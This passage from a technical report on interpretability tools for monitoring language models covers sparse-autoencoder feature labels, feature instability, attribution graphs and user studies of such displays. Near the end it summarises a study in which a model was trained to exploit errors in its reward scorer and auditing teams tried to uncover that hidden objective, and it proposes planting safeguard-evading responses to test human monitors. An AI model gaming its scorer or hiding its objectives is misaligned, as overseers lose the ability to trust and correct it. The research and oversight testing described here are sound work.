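Labels have the same problems because the models that write them are usually given only top examples. One labelling method on Neuronpedia gives the model 24 tokens around each strongest activation, along with the top ten output words. In a simpler failure, one stored label consists of the labelling model's working notes, including "Let's look for commonalities". Neuronpedia also lists two very different labels for the same feature, "con" from gemini-2.0-flash and "science/tech" from gpt-4.1-nano.

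A feature's label can be plausible but somewhat inaccurate. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines a feature whose label mentions physical actions and states involving force or effort. The feature was active on "growing" in a passage about growing grim about the mouth, which involves no effort. The examples that activate it most strongly suggest that it responds to verbs that go with parts of the body.

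An engineer can quickly check a feature's label by comparing it with the output words. For the feature about the word "page", the two agree. On another Neuronpedia page, the label mentions online documents, but the top output words are unrelated fragments with values of about 0.07. The label may be wrong, or the feature may affect the output only through later layers. The mismatch is a reason to read more examples before relying on the label.

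A better test is to use the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Researchers often have a language model make these predictions and then average its accuracy on active and inactive examples. Suppose the model is right about 90% of active tokens and 99% of inactive ones, for an average of 94.5%. If the feature is active on 0.03% of tokens, a million tokens include 300 active ones. The model would correctly predict that 270 of these are active, but it would also wrongly predict that about 10,000 inactive tokens are active.

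The label is right nine times out of ten when this feature is active, but the feature is active in less than 3% of the texts that fit the label. An engineer could trust the label when reading an alarm, but a flat line on the chart would not mean that the topic was absent.

### Features that don't come back

If an operator trains a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, some features appear in only one of the two runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by training 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The autoencoders differed only in the random numbers used in training. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

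On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features came back nearly every time, while a smaller number almost never did. If the running example's autoencoder behaved the same way, about 4,100 of its 16,384 features would have no match after retraining, and their charts would end there.

The stable features, the ones that came back, mattered more. In one test, Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction of the activation vectors and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to have labels about spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish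 the two groups with an accuracy of 0.88.

Together, unstable features cover much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. An operator could therefore monitor the region's total activity even if the individual features are unreliable.

The amount of training data also affects which features appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Their stricter test allowed each feature only one partner and required the pair to match in two ways. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

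Even the smaller autoencoders rebuilt the activation vectors nearly as well as the largest one. A good reconstruction score therefore does not mean that another run would find the same features. Labels can also differ widely between paired features that match only moderately well. In one pair, one label described medical topics and the other described mathematical expressions and code.

The safest approach is to keep the same autoencoder until the model changes. If the operator has to train a new one, software should match its features to the old ones and show a break in the chart wherever a feature has no good match. The operator can also train several autoencoders and monitor only the features that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from such features and found almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

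### Diagrams of attention and circuits

Feature pages show one feature at a time, but an engineer may want to know how several features led to a particular output. A circuit is a group of components that work together on a task. Interpretability researchers usually draw circuits as node-link diagrams, in which nodes stand for components and lines for connections. A matrix can show the same network, with a row and a column for each node and a coloured cell for each connection.

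Attention weights can also appear in either form. If every token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, a 20-token sentence has 210 weights per head. When these are drawn as lines between two copies of the sentence, most of the lines cross. In a 20 by 20 matrix, some common patterns are easy to recognise. A diagonal stripe means that each token attends to the one just before it, and a dark first column means that most attention goes to the first token. With cells of two by two pixels, all 448 heads of the small model described earlier would fit on one screen for a sentence this short, but at 500 tokens a single head would nearly fill the screen.

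A line diagram is better for seeing where one token gets its information, but a heavy line doesn't prove that a token was important. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this did not make the weights meaningless, partly because the alternative weights were artificial. Engineers can test whether a strong attention weight matters by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

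Attribution graphs show how features contribute to one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace part of the model with a network of more interpretable features, then draw a node for each active feature, input token and likely output word. The weight of a link shows how much one node directly raises or lowers another.

A complete attribution graph is too large to read. About a hundred features are active per token, so a 20-token prompt gives about 2,000 nodes and up to 2 million links. Software therefore prunes the graph by estimating each node's influence on the output. Suppose the output word receives weights of 6, −3 and 1 from features A, B and C. Ignoring signs, A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of the influence on the output. If A receives a weight of 4 from D and 1 from E, then D gets 80% of A's influence, or 48%, and E gets the other 12%. The software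 keeps the most influential nodes until they make up 80% of the combined influence of all nodes. In this example, it keeps A, D and B, and removes E and C.

With the default settings, pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. It could remove many features that are weak individually but matter together. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the source token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

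After pruning, the 20-token example would still have about 200 nodes, which is probably too many for a node-link diagram. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) compared node-link diagrams with matrices on networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. For networks of more than 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks, such as finding the node with the most connections, but node-link diagrams remained better for following a path.

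People usually use an attribution graph to follow paths, so a matrix can't fully replace the diagram. Researchers often group related features into a single node by hand, which makes the graph small enough to follow but adds their own judgement to it. For the 200-node example, a matrix with cells of five by five pixels would fit on a screen. An engineer could use it to find the features with the most connections, or to compare two prompts if both matrices list the same features in the same order. She could then open a node-link diagram of about 20 nodes around the feature that interests her.

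### Whether people find a display easy to use

Designers of displays for model internals often test how easy people find them to use. Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) present *NeuroViz*, a tool that animates the training of a small neural network. They asked 31 graduate students to try it and six other tools for about five to seven minutes each. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 81 and an older tool, TensorFlow Playground, averaged 78, but the difference was not significant. NeuroViz also had the highest trust rating, at 4.2 out of 5.

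Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. But the study did not test whether they had learned anything correct about the networks, so it can't show whether high trust in the tools would be justified.

The pilot study of SAEfarer also tested usability. Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and gave the tool an average usability score of 79. Some found the text examples too short to show what a feature meant. When users copied an example into the test box, the feature could respond differently because the rest of the article was missing. One student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues note that their participants may not explore a model the way professionals do.

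### Whether people can predict what a unit will do

In a stronger test, people predict how a unit, such as a neuron or a feature, will respond to a new input. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) did this with an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would have been right half the time.

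In one test, people chose which of two new images activated a unit more strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing artificial images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. This supports showing real examples on feature pages. But one of the two new images always activated the unit strongly and the other hardly at all, so the test provides little evidence about moderate activations.

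Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered part of an image in one of two places, and people judged which placement would affect the unit more. Without examples, people were right 60% of the time. Artificial images raised this to 68%, and other kinds of example raised it to 66% or 67%. People who can recognise what activates a unit may therefore be poor at judging which part of the input causes the response.

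Newer models may not be easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 answers about units in nine image models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

These results may not carry over to text, because people can take in a photograph at a glance but have to read each passage. The closest equivalent for language models is the automatic test of labels described above. In that test, a language model makes the predictions instead of a person, so a high score doesn't mean an engineer reading the same page would predict the feature's behaviour correctly.

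### Whether people can find a planted fault

Engineers who monitor models need to detect faults, and researchers can test whether they do by planting some. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in the data, such as missing values replaced by an average. They observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools that chart how a model's inputs affect its predictions, and surveyed 197 others. Many participants trusted the tools too much, and few could describe the charts correctly. Some noticed something odd but thought of a plausible reason for it instead of investigating.

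The tools charted named inputs such as age, which are easier to understand than activations, and data scientists read charts as part of their job. An operator should therefore not assume that experienced engineers will notice when a feature page is misleading.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed people pictures that highlighted the parts of an image a classifier had relied on. People largely failed to recognise faulty classifiers from the highlighting, and judged mainly by whether the predictions were right. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), the researchers trained image classifiers to rely on spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. Three kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing the cue when users did not know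 what to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also suggested a cue that the model did not use.

Tests of this kind on language models are rare. The most relevant one is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who had not been told about this objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

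This is good evidence that experts with enough access can find a planted fault, but much weaker evidence for the value of feature displays. The successful teams also had the training data, which an engineer investigating a live response may not have. All four teams knew they were looking for a problem in one model and had days to find it, so their task was closer to diagnosis than to monitoring.

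### The dispute over evaluating visual analytics systems

Researchers often criticise visual analytics papers for testing complex systems on too few people and too few real tasks. For *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (2022), Wu, Deng and colleagues collected such criticisms from 24 researchers who had built these systems, then asked 17 researchers how to answer them. They also checked how systems were tested in 30 papers from a major 2021 conference.

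In 22 of the 30 papers, researchers observed people using the system, with about five participants on average. Twelve papers described how an imaginary user might work with the system, which two of the interviewees said was not an evaluation. Only three papers compared the system with an alternative in a controlled experiment, with an average of 18 participants. At most two papers measured how well people performed a task.

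Small samples can reveal that a button is confusing, but they can't establish that people will detect a fault. If five out of five engineers notice a planted change, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%. If 18 out of 18 notice it, the rate is probably at least 85%.

The researchers respond that controlled experiments are often impractical. Many systems support work that no earlier system supported, so there is no fair alternative to compare them with. There are few standard data sets or tasks, and many older systems are unavailable because nobody published the code. Some interviewees also argued that complicated work needs a complicated display, and that a system succeeds if it improves people's work. They thought a detailed study of a few experts using their own data can reveal more about this than a simple test with many students.

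This is a reasonable defence of small studies as a first step, but it doesn't justify claims that a system helps people find faults. Several interviewees also wanted stronger evidence. They suggested testing a system with one of its parts removed, comparing it with an early prototype, or recording how people use it over a long period. One interviewee said many systems are never used because they are too complex.

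The defence is also less convincing for a monitoring display, because the operator already has a current display to compare it with and plenty of recorded data. To test a new feature display, the operator could replay 20 recorded hours to each engineer, half with the current display and half with the new one. Some hours would contain a planted change, such as 40 responses that use the same trick to get round the safeguards. The engineer would decide for each hour whether to wake the safety team, and software would record the decision and how long it took.

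The planted changes should be rare, because people miss more targets when targets seldom appear. But with two changes per engineer, a team of five would have only ten chances to detect one. So the operator would have to repeat the test over several months, perhaps by occasionally adding a planted change to an ordinary shift.
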